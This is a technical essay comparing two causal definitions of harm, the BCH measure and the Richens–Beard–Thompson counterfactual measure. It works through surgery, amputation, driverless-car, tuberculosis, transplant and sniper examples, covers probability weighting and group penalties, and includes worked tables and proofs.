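For a default of 1, the paper's figures are the average distance from the default, which differs from what its formula gives. A patient who would die in surgery cannot reach a utility of 1 under either option, so the formula compares death with a utility of 0.5. Both figures are too high by 0.5p, so they still rank the options correctly. Surgery does less expected harm if p is below 0.5.

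For a patient used to the medication, whose default is 0.5, the ranking changes. Medication does no harm, and surgery does some harm whenever p is above 0. According to the paper, this captures the idea that one should not risk a bad outcome when another option guarantees a good enough one. Avoiding surgery is sensible if p is 0.2, but the advice would be the same if surgery killed one patient in a billion and cured the rest.

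### Expected harm as capped utility

Both rankings follow from a general result that *Quantifying Harm* does not state. Suppose the only causation involved is but-for causation, so holding variables fixed never leads to a better outcome than changing the action alone. Then the action with the least expected harm is the one with the highest expected utility, if we count any utility above the default as equal to the default.

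To prove this, let v be the capped utility, min(u, d). In a given context, let v(x) be its value if the agent takes action x, and let v* be its highest value over all the available actions. The harm that x does in that context is v* − v(x), as we can check in two cases:

- If the utility of x is at or above d, then v(x) = d. A capped utility cannot be higher than d, so v* = d too, and the difference is 0. The harm is also 0, because H1 fails.
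- If the utility of x is below d, then v(x) is simply that utility. The formula for harm subtracts it from the highest value of min(d, u) that any alternative reaches, or gives 0 if no alternative does better. This is again v* − v(x).

Averaging over contexts gives:

expected harm of x = E[max over actions of min(u, d)] − E[min(u, d) if the agent takes x]

The first term is the same whichever action the agent takes, so minimising expected harm only requires maximising the second expectation. With a default of 1, the first term in the surgery example is 1 − 0.5p. Subtracting each capped expected utility, 0.5 or 1 − p, gives the figures in the first row of the table.

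If no outcome is better than the default, the cap makes no difference, and minimising expected harm is the same as maximising expected utility. If some outcomes are better than the default, their gains above it are not counted. For a default d between 0.5 and 1, medication has an expected capped utility of 0.5 and surgery has one of d(1 − p), so surgery does less expected harm only if d(1 − p) is above 0.5. If surgery kills one patient in a hundred (p = 0.01), minimising expected harm means choosing medication at a default of 0.50 and surgery at 0.51. Without a general rule for setting the default, this sensitivity is a practical problem.

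The result also reduces the information we need to rank treatments. A treatment's average capped utility depends only on how patients fare under that treatment, which a randomised trial can show. To calculate the amount of harm, we would also need to know how the same patient would have fared under each of the other treatments, which no trial can show. Suppose that two treatments each cure half of all patients, that the rest die, and that the default is to be cured. If both treatments cure the same people, neither does any harm. If each cures exactly the people the other fails to cure, each has an expected harm of 0.5. The trial results are the same in both cases, and the treatments tie in both.

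This works if the default is a fixed number or depends on something a doctor can observe, such as the patient's history. It fails if the default is whatever would have happened to the patient without treatment, because min(u, d) then combines two outcomes that nobody can observe together. Richens and colleagues, who compare each action with a default action, point out that one can evaluate expected utility from data alone, but that their harm penalty requires a causal model. By contrast, in the but-for case with a fixed default, choosing by BCH harm is as easy as choosing by expected utility.

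The ranking also cannot be circular, because each action has a single capped expected utility. Other measures of harm can produce circular rankings. In *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) compare three imaginary treatment options for tuberculosis by how many patients would do worse under one than under another. Strong antibiotics are no more harmful than no treatment, and weak antibiotics are no more harmful than strong ones, but weak antibiotics are more harmful than no treatment. Their comparison ignores how much worse each patient does. With the utilities they use for illustration, all three options have an expected utility of 3.5, so the BCH measure ranks them equally if the default is above every outcome.

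### Published relatives of the result

Without the cap, v* − v(x) is what decision theorists call regret or opportunity loss, the difference between the best result one could have had and the result one got. Boncompte Pons (2018) credits Szaniawski with showing that the lowest expected opportunity loss equals the expected value of perfect information, which is how much better one would do on average by knowing the true state of the world before choosing. The lowest expected harm also equals this value if we measure it in capped utility. In the surgery example with a default of 1 and p below 0.5, the lowest expected harm is 0.5p. A perfect test for who will die in surgery would raise average utility by the same amount, since the doctor could give those patients medication instead and they would end up at 0.5 rather than 0.

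The closest published result is a theorem in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2025). A counterfactual loss measures how bad a decision is, given what would have happened under the alternatives. Koch and Imai prove that the kind of data a randomised trial provides is enough to compare any two policies if and only if the loss is additive. An additive loss is a sum of terms that each involve the decision and the outcome of one option, plus a term that can involve all the outcomes together but not the decision. That last term cancels when we compare policies. In the but-for case, BCH harm has this form, and v* is the term that cancels. Koch and Imai give regret as an example of a counterfactual loss, but do not discuss the BCH definition or a cap at a default.

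The subtraction also matters for consistency. Some theories of regret give large losses more than proportional weight, to explain how people choose between gambles. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, show that such preferences can become circular when we judge each option's realised outcomes against the other options available. The preferences are consistent if we define them over complete lists of what would happen under every option. BCH harm does not need this remedy in the but-for case, because removing an option can change how much harm the others do but not how they rank.

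### What preemption changes

When held-fixed variables matter, the best causal contrast can depend on the action taken, because different actions produce different facts to hold fixed. The first term in the equation for expected harm then differs between actions, which can change the ranking of actions.

Suppose a patient's leg infection will be fatal unless a surgeon amputates the leg or an antibiotic works. The antibiotic works in 30% of patients, and nobody can tell in advance which ones. Full health has a utility of 1, life after amputation 0.4 and death 0, and the default utility is 1. The model includes a variable for whether the infection kills the patient.

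| | Expected utility | Expected harm from but-for causes | Expected harm with held-fixed variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amputate | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Give the antibiotic | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

If we count only but-for causes, amputation causes a harm of 0.6 to the 30% of patients whom the antibiotic would have cured and none to the rest, for an average of 0.18. The antibiotic causes a harm of 0.4 to the 70% of patients it fails to cure, for an average of 0.28. Amputation is therefore less harmful, as the capped utilities imply.

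Under the full definition, however, amputation harms every patient, because we can hold fixed that the infection did not kill them, as in the earlier example of the gangrenous leg. The expected harm of amputation rises to 0.6, so a surgeon who minimised expected harm would give the antibiotic, and 70% of patients would die. If we count only strict harm, we get the original figures again, because H3 excludes the patients who would have died without the amputation.

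With preemption, we also need to know more than how many patients live and die under each treatment. The extra harm from amputation arises because the model has a variable for death from the infection, and we can't determine from survival data alone whether to include one. Preemption also affects the two treatments that Richens, Beard and Thompson use to motivate their definition.

### Weighting the probabilities

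*Quantifying Harm* argues that expected harm sometimes gives unreasonable advice, using the example of a manufacturer of driverless cars. The cars can drive at the speed limit, with a one in a million chance of a fatal accident per trip, or at 80% of the limit, with half that chance. Arriving quickly has a utility of 1, arriving slowly 0.9, and dying −1,000,000. The default utility is 1. In the example, most people prefer the faster car even after learning the figures.

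| Context | Probability | Harm at the speed limit | Harm at 80% of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accident at either speed | 999,999 in 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Accident only at the speed limit | 1 in 2,000,000 | 1,000,000.9 | 0 |
| Accident at either speed | 1 in 2,000,000 | 0 | 0 |

The expected harm is about 0.5 at the speed limit and 0.1 at the lower speed, so the slower car is less harmful. It also has higher expected utility, since the two measures must give the same ranking when the default is the best possible outcome. Lowering the default to 0.9 does not reverse this ranking, because the slower car then does no harm.

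*Quantifying Harm* replaces each probability with a weight to match people's preference. A weighting function w turns a probability into another number between 0 and 1, and the weighted expected harm of x is the sum of w(Pr(c)) × h(x, c). If people treat a chance of 1 in 2,000,000 as 0 and a chance of 999,999 in 1,000,000 as 1, the weighted harm is 0 at the speed limit and 0.1 at the lower speed, so the faster car now seems less harmful.

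Different utilities would explain the preference as well as weights do, so the example does not show that we need weights. If death has utility −100,000 instead of −1,000,000, the expected harm at the speed limit falls to about 0.05, and the faster car is less harmful even without weighting. The paper's choice of −1,000,000 implies that a driver would accept about ten million slow trips to avoid one death, far more than anyone makes in a lifetime.

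It is also doubtful that a manufacturer should use such weights. If its cars make a billion trips, it can expect about 1,000 deaths at the speed limit and 500 at the lower speed. If it counts the risk on each trip as 0 and then adds up the trips, the 500 extra deaths do not count. *Quantifying Harm* suggests that people's neglect of familiar risks might reflect a real preference, since they regard driving as part of normal life. It acknowledges that policymakers will have to weigh how people judge risks against how they should judge them.

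The idea of weighting comes from research on how people perceive risk. Heidari, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes*, use it to explain why people prefer some ways of spreading a fixed amount of harm over others. They assume that people overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. One standard weighting function with this property is w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α), with α between 0 and 1. The table applies this function, with α = 0.5, to four ways of imposing one unit of harm on a group of 100 people.

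| Who bears the risk | Expected harm | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|
| One person, with certainty | 1 | 1.00 |
| Two people, with a chance of 1/2 each | 1 | 0.87 |
| Three people, with a chance of 1/3 each | 1 | 1.05 |
| All 100 people, with a chance of 1/100 each | 1 | 11.70 |

For this family of functions, Heidari and colleagues prove that dividing the risk equally between two people always gives the lowest total. They compare such results with the American military draft, which moved from keeping all eligible men uncertain for years to concentrating the risk on one age group at a time. They stress that they are describing how people see such policies, not recommending any.

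### Splitting a context

*Quantifying Harm* applies its weights to the probabilities of individual contexts. This is a problem because a modeller can always split a context into several by adding a detail that affects no one. Splitting a context does not change expected harm, but it can greatly change weighted harm.

In the driving example, we could divide the accident-free context by the second in which the trip begins, giving ten million equally likely contexts, each with a probability of about 1 in 10,000,000. If w gives a weight of 0 to a probability of 1 in 2,000,000, it should also give 0 to these smaller probabilities. The weighted harm of driving slowly then falls from 0.1 to 0, so the two speeds have the same weighted harm.

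When people overestimate small probabilities, splitting has the opposite effect. With the function in the last table, a harm of 1 with a probability of 0.01 has a weighted value of about 0.12. If we split that context into ten, each with a probability of 0.001, the total rises to about 0.72. Splitting would never change the total only if w(p + q) always equalled w(p) + w(q), which leaves only w(p) = p, and that means no weighting.

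The objection therefore shows that the definition fails as written, but not that the idea behind it does. Heidari and colleagues apply the weight to each person's total probability of harm, which stays the same however finely we divide the contexts. They consider only one size of harm, but we can extend their approach to different sizes with a method from rank-dependent utility, one of the theories they mention. We order the possible amounts of harm, starting from zero, and multiply each increase from one amount to the next by the weight of the probability of suffering at least the higher amount. At the lower speed, the only increase is 0.1, with a weight of 1. At the speed limit, it is 1,000,000.9, with a weight of 0. The weighted harms are again 0.1 and 0, and splitting contexts no longer changes them.

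Richens and colleagues object instead that it is unclear how to choose the weights systematically. *Quantifying Harm* offers some guidance. People tend to neglect small risks they know from experience and exaggerate those they know only from descriptions, although a recent shock can reverse this. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, which increased the number of deaths.

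This guidance suggests whether a weight is likely to be too high or too low, but not by how much. The exception for recent shocks also makes it hard to prove wrong, since the same driver may give a fatal accident no weight today and too much after a death in the family. The complaint is therefore fair for the driving example, where the weights seem chosen to produce a preference we already know. It is less fair to weighting in general, because Heidari and colleagues fix the shape of the weighting function in advance, using other people's experiments, and then work out which policies people should prefer.

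### Harm to groups

The simplest way to measure harm to a group is to add up the harm to its members. *Quantifying Harm* gives two reasons for caution. One person's harm of 1 may not be comparable with another's, and a total does not show who bears the harm.

Adding up harms also means that enough small harms outweigh a large one. Norcross, in *Comparing Harms*, asks whether we may kill an innocent person to relieve a vast number of people of minor headaches. *Quantifying Harm* discusses a related puzzle in which three judgements form a circle. One death seems worse than five million moderate headaches, the headaches seem worse than five million people each running a one in a million risk of death, and that risk seems worse than one death. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, uses the last two judgements to argue against the first, and concludes that enough headaches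 can be worse than a death.

*Quantifying Harm* replies that the two comparisons involve different risks. One involves driving to a pharmacy for headache tablets, a familiar risk that people ignore, and the other involves exposure to poisonous gas, a frightening risk that they exaggerate. This plausibly explains why people make all three judgements, but it does not answer Norcross's argument, because about five people can be expected to die in either case, and his principles apply only when other things are equal.

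*Quantifying Harm* adds a penalty to account for who bears the harm. The modeller lists the groups that a policy must not single out. If the average harm in any of these groups exceeds the population average by more than β, we add α to the total harm. Suppose a policy does one unit of harm to each of 1,000 people in a population of 100,000, and β is 0.5. If the victims are chosen at random, everyone has an expected harm of 0.01, and the total is 1,000. If the victims make up one of the listed groups, that group's average is 1, and the total is 1,000 + α.

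A single person can also count as a group, which *Quantifying Harm* uses to explain why one death seems worse than any number of headaches. But α is a fixed number, so enough headaches will outweigh the death and the penalty together. A large α has another drawback, because a policy can avoid the penalty by harming everyone else too. In the example, a harm of 0.51 to each of the other 99,000 people would bring the difference between the averages below 0.5. If α were 100,000, the formula would rank this policy higher, although it does about 50,000 more units of harm and helps nobody.

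### Billy's organs

*Quantifying Harm* also claims that adding up harms, with suitable defaults, avoids a well-known objection to maximising utility. Suppose five patients will die without transplants of different organs, and Billy, who is healthy, is walking past the hospital. Killing him for his organs would save all five, so maximising expected utility seems to recommend it. The paper sets the default for Billy and the patients at their current health, and concludes that taking Billy's organs harms him, while leaving him alone harms no one.

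The second half of this conclusion does not follow. Suppose that health has a utility of 1, the patients' current condition 0.3 and death 0. If the hospital leaves Billy alone, the patients die and end up below their default of 0.3. They would have lived if it had taken his organs, so H2 also holds. Leaving Billy alone therefore harms each of the five patients by 0.3, or 1.5 in total, while killing him harms him by 1. Minimising total harm would then require killing Billy, as it would whenever the patients' current condition has a utility above 0.2.

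Leaving Billy alone harms no one only if the patients' default utility is 0, which assumes that they die. Beckers and colleagues allow this because their default can vary with the context. One could argue that the patients have no claim to Billy's organs and so cannot expect to live. But, as in Betty's case, a default of 0 would mean that even a nurse who switched off a patient's ventilator did no harm.

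The group penalty, which the paper suggests as an alternative analysis, works better here. If Billy counts as a group and β is 0.5, killing him incurs the penalty, because his harm is 1 and the average over the six people is 1/6. Leaving him alone does not, because the patients' harm of 0.3 is only slightly above the average of 0.25. The totals are 1 + α for killing him and 1.5 for leaving him alone, so killing him is more harmful for any α above 0.5, even if the patients' default is their current state of health.

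## The rival definition, and two treatments worked through under both

Richens, Beard and Thompson define harm by comparing how a person fared with how they would have fared if the agent had taken a default action instead. They introduce the definition with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 has a 60% chance of curing a patient and otherwise does nothing. Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. The survival rate is 80% either way, because half of the patients whom treatment 1 fails to cure recover on their own. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1 because it never harms anyone, but they cite no study of this preference.

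Three independent traits determine how each patient responds. Half of all patients are robust, meaning they recover without treatment. Forty percent are resistant to treatment 1, and 20 percent are allergic to treatment 2. Resistance makes no difference to robust patients, so there are six groups.

| Patients | Share | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, not allergic | 40% | Live | Live | Live |
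| Robust, allergic | 10% | Live | Live | Die |
| Not robust, not resistant, not allergic | 24% | Die | Live | Live |
| Not robust, not resistant, allergic | 6% | Die | Live | Die |
| Not robust, resistant, not allergic | 16% | Die | Die | Live |
| Not robust, resistant, allergic | 4% | Die | Die | Die |

### Utility lost relative to a default action

Write a for the action taken, y for the outcome and ā for the default action. The RBT definition gives the harm as:

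h(a, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, y) × max(0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y))

The sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have produced, and P is the probability of that outcome given what actually happened. The full version also includes known circumstances that the action cannot affect, such as the patient's medical history. Because the maximum is inside the sum, cases where the default action would have been worse count as 0 and do not offset the others.

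Let survival have a utility of 1 and death 0, and let the default action be no treatment. Suppose a patient dies after treatment 2. She must have been allergic, and half of allergic patients are robust, so there is a 0.5 chance that she would have lived without treatment. The harm is therefore 0.5. If a patient dies after treatment 1, the harm is 0, since she would also have died without it.

We find the expected harm before treatment by averaging the harm over the possible outcomes. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, with a harm of 0.5 for each, so its expected harm is 0.1. This is the fraction of all patients who die from the treatment but would otherwise have lived. The expected harm of treatment 1 is 0.

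Richens and colleagues define benefit in the same way, with the two utilities swapped, and prove that:

expected benefit − expected harm = E[U | a] − E[U | ā]

The proof uses the fact that max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z for any number z. If z is the utility someone gains from an action relative to the default action, their benefit minus their harm is z, and averaging over everyone gives the theorem. Treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while treatment 2 has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, which is the gain in survival from 50% to 80%. Someone who maximises expected utility is indifferent between the treatments, because they accept extra harm that comes with an equal extra benefit.

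### Penalising harm

Richens and colleagues give harm extra weight by replacing the utility U with a harm-penalised utility, V = U − λh, where λ is the agent's harm aversion. When λ is 0, the agent maximises expected utility. When λ is positive, it prefers an action to the default action only if the expected benefit is more than (1 + λ) times the expected harm.

The expected value of V is 0.8 for treatment 1, 0.8 − 0.1λ for treatment 2 and 0.5 for no treatment. Treatment 1 is better than treatment 2 for any positive λ. If treatment 1 is unavailable, treatment 2 is better than no treatment only when λ is below 3, because its benefit is four times its harm.

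Penalising harm differs from avoiding risk. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages an investment for Alice with a mean return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. It can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 to the return whatever happens, or cancel the investment and give Alice $80. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies by 20, which would turn a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. A risk-averse assistant, which subtracts a penalty for variance, never makes the clever trade, because it counts ordinary market swings against the trade. It multiplies the investment if the penalty is small and cancels it if the penalty is large. If the default action is to leave the investment alone, the trade does no harm, and a harm-averse assistant chooses it once λ is above about 11.9.

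Richens and colleagues also apply the penalty to doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a model fitted to trial data and a default of no drug. The best dose is 19.3 mg a day without a penalty and 17.3 mg when λ is 100. They emphasise that a patient can avoid 90% of the expected harm by giving up only 2% of the drug's effect, but the expected harm is already small. With their parameters, the best dose improves symptoms by an average of 10.4 points, and its expected harm is only about 0.005 points. Avoiding 90% of that harm means giving up about 0.2 points of improvement, which is worthwhile only if λ is above about 40.

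Their most general result concerns objectives calculated only from actions and their outcomes, as in most machine learning. They prove that, under mild conditions, any such objective will recommend needless harm in some environment. Harm is needless in this sense if another action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. (They call the needlessly harmful action "strictly harmful", which has nothing to do with strict harm in the BCH definition.)

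A designer could make an algorithm favour treatment 1 by counting deaths after treatment 2 as worse than other deaths. In a second, hypothetical population, only non-robust patients have the allergy, and treatment 1 cures every non-robust patient but kills 40% of robust ones. The survival rates are still 50%, 80% and 80%, so the algorithm still chooses treatment 1. But treatment 1 now kills 20% of the population, all of whom would have lived without it, while treatment 2 kills nobody who would have lived without it. No objective based on these survival rates can choose the less harmful treatment in both populations.

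The same limitation applies to estimating harm. When the only outcomes are life and death, expected harm cannot exceed either the death rate under the action or the survival rate under the default action. The survival rates are therefore consistent with an expected harm anywhere from 0 to 0.2 for each treatment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) uses bounds of this kind to study how much harm an AI system expects its own decisions to cause. The printed bounds contain a survival rate where there should be a death rate, so they would put the harm of treatment 1 between 0.3 and 0.5, although only 20% of patients die.

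### Naming the default action

Under the RBT definition, we must choose a default action before we can calculate harm. The table gives each option's expected harm relative to each possible default.

| What the doctor does | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment 1 | Default: treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 |

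The wording of a question often implies a default. If guidelines require treatment 1 and a negligent doctor gives no treatment, Richens and colleagues use treatment 1 as the default. If the patient dies, the harm is 0.6, because treatment 1 would have saved 60% of the patients who die untreated. If a passing stranger doesn't treat the same patient, Richens and colleagues use "no treatment" as the default, so the stranger does no harm.

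Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is what a doctor ought to do, the standard treatment counts as harmless even when it unintentionally harms someone. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison. If guidelines require treatment 2 and a patient dies of the allergic reaction, we can still compare treatment 2 with no treatment, which gives a harm of 0.5. They add that an action does no harm relative to itself, but this does not make it harmless. This answers the objection, but it means that "did the treatment harm her?" can have several correct answers.

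Other researchers have chosen defaults to suit their problems. Sawant and Stensrud compare a new treatment with the standard of care. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has no fixed default and compares an action with one that does worse on average. Under that rule, treatment 2 harms 10% of patients relative to no treatment, but the rule cannot compare the two treatments because neither does better on average.

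*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies software that gives a human expert a shortlist of answers to choose from. The software does harm when the expert would have been right alone but is wrong with the shortlist, so the default action is to let the expert work alone. Richens and colleagues' formula starts from what the expert did with the software. Straitouri and colleagues instead start from what the expert did alone and ask what would have happened with the software, so they can measure a harmful system's harm without deploying it. Both versions have the same average because they count the same cases.

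### Choosing causal paths

Richens and colleagues define path-specific harm for cases where we want to count only some of an action's effects. The modeller chooses which arrows in the causal graph to include, then replaces the action with the default action and lets the change spread only along those arrows. Along any other arrow, a variable still responds to the value its cause actually had.

They describe a badly designed trial in which patients who do not get the drug receive extra care instead. Suppose a patient takes the drug and dies, but extra care would have saved her with or without the drug. Without the drug, she would have received the extra care and lived, so the total harm is 1. If we exclude the arrow from the drug to the extra care, she would have received neither the drug nor the extra care and died anyway. The drug's direct harm is therefore 0, and the fault is in the design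 of the trial.

Excluding an arrow under the rival definition often has the same effect as holding a variable fixed under the BCH definition. But under the rival definition the person asking the question chooses the paths, whereas Richens and colleagues liken the BCH definition to calculating the path-specific harm for every set of paths and keeping the largest. Beckers and colleagues complained that the rival definition comes with no explanation of when to restrict the paths. Richens and colleagues answered that researchers who measure path-specific effects in other fields also have to choose the paths themselves.

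### Recovering one definition from the other

In a model with a single action and a single outcome, there are no other variables to hold fixed, and Richens and colleagues show how to recover the yes-or-no BCH definition from theirs. We take one fully specified context, let utility depend only on the outcome, and calculate the harm relative to every possible default action. The action harmed the person in the BCH sense if the largest of these amounts is above 0 and the person's utility is below the default utility. To recover the amount of BCH harm, we also have to cap the utility of each alternative at the default utility before comparing.

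We must find the largest amount of harm for each patient before averaging. In the table of default actions, the largest average harm from giving no treatment is 0.40, relative to treatment 2. But 46% of patients die without treatment and would have survived with at least one of the two treatments, so the average of the largest amounts is 0.46.

A more general result holds in the other direction. *Quantifying Harm* mentions that, in a fixed context, one could set the default utility to the utility of the default action. If we do this in every context, BCH harm equals RBT harm without path restrictions, provided the default action is one of the available alternatives and utility depends only on the outcome.

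The BCH formula subtracts the actual utility from either the default d or the best causal contrast, whichever is lower. The default action would have produced a utility of d, so the best contrast is at least d. The harm is therefore max(0, d − u(o)), which is the RBT formula for a known context. Holding variables fixed can only raise the best contrast, which is already at least d, so it doesn't change the result. The RBT measure of total harm is thus a special case of the BCH measure, with a default utility that varies from patient to patient.

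### The two treatments under the BCH definition

*Quantifying Harm* takes being cured as the default (d = 1) and compares each treatment with both alternatives. It reports that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%.

But-for causation alone does not distinguish the treatments. Treatment 1 is a but-for cause of death for the 16% of patients who are resistant but neither robust nor allergic, since treatment 2 would have saved them. Treatment 2 is also a but-for cause of death for 16% of patients, made up of the 10% who are robust and allergic and the 6% whom only treatment 1 would have saved. The tie follows from the earlier result about capped utility, because both treatments have the same survival rate.

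The difference between 16% and 20% therefore comes entirely from the 4% of patients who die whatever the doctor does. *Quantifying Harm* counts treatment 2 as harming them because it kills them before the disease can, whereas treatment 1 only fails to stop the disease. Batman's heart attack likewise kills him before the cannonball arrives.

*Quantifying Harm* gives this argument without a causal model, but we can build one. Let T be 0 for no treatment, 1 for treatment 1 and 2 for treatment 2. The context consists of R, S and G, which are 1 if the patient is robust, resistant to treatment 1 and allergic to treatment 2. C is 1 if the treatment cures the disease, A is 1 if the allergic reaction kills the patient, D is 1 if the disease does, and O is 1 if the patient lives. The equations are:

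C = (T = 1 and not-S) or (T = 2 and not-G)

A = (T = 2) and G

D = not-R and not-C and not-A

O = not-A and not-D

These equations reproduce the outcomes of all six groups. The next table applies them to a patient from the 4%, who is resistant and allergic but not robust.

| | C | A | D | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor gives treatment 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch to no treatment | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
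| Switch to no treatment and hold D at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Doctor gives treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Switch to treatment 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch to treatment 2 and hold A at 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

After treatment 2, we can hold fixed that the disease did not kill the patient. If we then remove the treatment, the patient lives, so treatment 2 caused the death. After treatment 1, the most promising fact to hold fixed is that no allergic reaction killed the patient. But if we then switch to treatment 2, the disease still kills the patient, because the first equation implies that treatment 2 does not cure people who are allergic to it. The patient also dies whichever other variables we hold fixed, so treatment 1 did not cause the death.

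The figure of 16% depends on that first equation. Suppose instead that treatment 2 cures the disease in everyone, and that allergic patients die only because of the reaction:

C = (T = 1 and not-S) or (T = 2)

Every patient still has the same outcome under every option. But in the last row of the table, C is now 1, D is 0 and the patient lives. So treatment 1 also caused the deaths of the 4%, and its harm rises to 20%, the same as treatment 2's.

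Either equation fits the story, and the second is at least as natural. An allergy to an antibiotic, for example, does not usually stop it from killing bacteria. With the second equation, the BCH definition no longer explains why doctors would favour treatment 1.

The choice of variables also matters. If we keep the first equation for C but leave out D, and let O depend directly on R, C and A, we can no longer hold fixed that the disease did not kill the patient, and the harm of treatment 2 falls to 16%. If we use the second equation and leave out both C and D, so that A is the only variable between the treatment and the outcome, treatment 1 harms 20% of patients and treatment 2 harms 16%. Which treatment does more harm therefore depends on the model, even though what happens to every patient under every option is the same in all four models.

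### What happens when an option disappears

BCH harm also depends on which options the doctor has. The figures below are for the original equations, with a cure as the default.

| Available options | Harm from no treatment | Harm from treatment 1 | Harm from treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment and treatment 1 | 30% | 0 | – |
| No treatment and treatment 2 | 40% | – | 20% |
| All three | 46% | 16% | 20% |

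If treatment 2 is unavailable, treatment 1 harms nobody, because the patients who die after it would also have died untreated. Once a hospital acquires treatment 2, treatment 1 harms 16% of patients, although neither the drug nor the patients have changed. Richens and colleagues think people would normally call treatment 1 less effective for those patients, and harmful only if it were worse than no treatment.

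Beckers and colleagues could reply that a doctor who withholds something that would have saved a patient does harm them. That is plausible if the doctor knows which treatment the patient needs, but here nobody knows. It is also odd that the harm from a treatment depends on which other treatments are available. A hospital that wanted to report less harm could reduce the harm from treatment 1 from 16% to 0 by no longer stocking treatment 2. If its doctors would have given everyone treatment 1 anyway, not stocking treatment 2 harms nobody either.

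The harm of treatment 2 is 20% whether or not treatment 1 exists. Everyone it kills dies of an allergic reaction that they would not have had without treatment, and we can hold fixed that the disease did not kill them.

### The arguments for each set of figures

*Quantifying Harm* identifies three differences between the definitions. Richens and colleagues use but-for causation, compare each treatment only with no treatment, and take the untreated outcome as the default. The table varies these choices, using the original equations.

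| Alternatives considered | Default utility | Variables held fixed? | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | No treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment (RBT) | Untreated outcome | No | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| All | Untreated outcome | Yes | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| No treatment | Cure | Yes | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| All | Cure | No | 16% | 16% | 46% |
| All (BCH) | Cure | Yes | 16% | 20% | 46% |

*Quantifying Harm* objects mainly to the last column of the RBT figures. If no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, and *Quantifying Harm* concludes that the doctor should then prefer no treatment to treatment 2. It calls this result inappropriate and contrary to medical practice, since treatment 2 raises survival from 50% to 80%. It argues that patients can reasonably expect a cure when such effective treatments are available.

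Richens and colleagues tell doctors to maximise U − λh, not to minimise harm, so the conclusion does not automatically follow. With λ at 1, treatment 2 scores 0.7 and no treatment scores 0.5. The objection is stronger at the levels of harm aversion they use. In the aripiprazole example, they set λ at 10 and 100, and describe a relatively large value as appropriate to ensure the high ratio of benefit to harm that medicine requires. At λ = 10, treatment 2 scores −0.2. If it were the only treatment available, the doctor would withhold it, and 50% of patients would die instead of 20%.

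Richens and colleagues appeal to the way researchers report the harms of medicines. Trials compare patients who take a drug with a control group who take a placebo or nothing, not with an imaginary group in which each patient receives whatever would have worked best for them. Richens and colleagues accept that the second comparison may suit a doctor who can foresee how each patient will respond, but they object that the BCH definition imposes it on everyone.

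This is a good argument for their baseline, but it does not support their figures of 0 and 10%. A trial would find that 50% of the control group and 20% of each treated group died, so by this measure neither treatment does any harm. Richens and colleagues note that one can connect individual harms to the risks that trials report by assuming that a patient's outcome with treatment is independent of their outcome without it. This gives 10% for both treatments. That figure is correct for treatment 2, where the assumption happens to be true, but the assumption is false for treatment 1, where the true figure is 0.

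Trials also record what patients die of. A safety report would list fatal allergic reactions in 20% of patients on treatment 2, and in nobody on treatment 1 or in the control group. Neither group's analysis includes these figures, but both definitions can produce them. The BCH definition does so if the only alternative is no treatment, as in the third row of the table. Under the RBT definition, we keep no treatment as the default action and exclude the arrow from A to D, so that we ignore the deaths from disease that the reaction forestalled. The figures also fit the original explanation that doctors favour treatment 1 because its patients die of the disease and not of the drug.

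## Single cases on which the two definitions disagree

The two groups also argue from invented cases with one victim and no uncertainty, so each definition gives a definite answer once we fix the model and baseline.

### The officer and the two snipers

A soldier has fallen into a river and is drowning. His officer, who has a duty to save him if he can, stands on the bank. Two enemy snipers are watching. The first will shoot the soldier if the officer swims out to him, and the second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays where he is, and the second sniper kills the soldier.

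Let R be 1 if the officer attempts a rescue, and let S₁ and S₂ be 1 if the first and second snipers shoot, respectively. Then S₁ = R and S₂ = not-R. The soldier lives only if the officer swims out and neither sniper shoots. His utility is 1 if he lives and 0 if he dies.

| | R | S₁ | S₂ | The soldier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 0 | 0 | 1 | Dies |
| Set R to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Dies |
| Set R to 1 and hold S₁ at 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Lives |
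| Set S₂ to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Dies |

Under the BCH definition, we can hold fixed that the first sniper did not shoot. If the officer then swims out, the second sniper does not shoot either, and the soldier lives. With a default utility of 1, staying on the bank therefore caused a harm of 1. It was also a strict harm, because a rescue attempt would have left the soldier no worse off. Under the RBT definition, the harm is 0 whichever action we take as the default, since the soldier dies under both actions.

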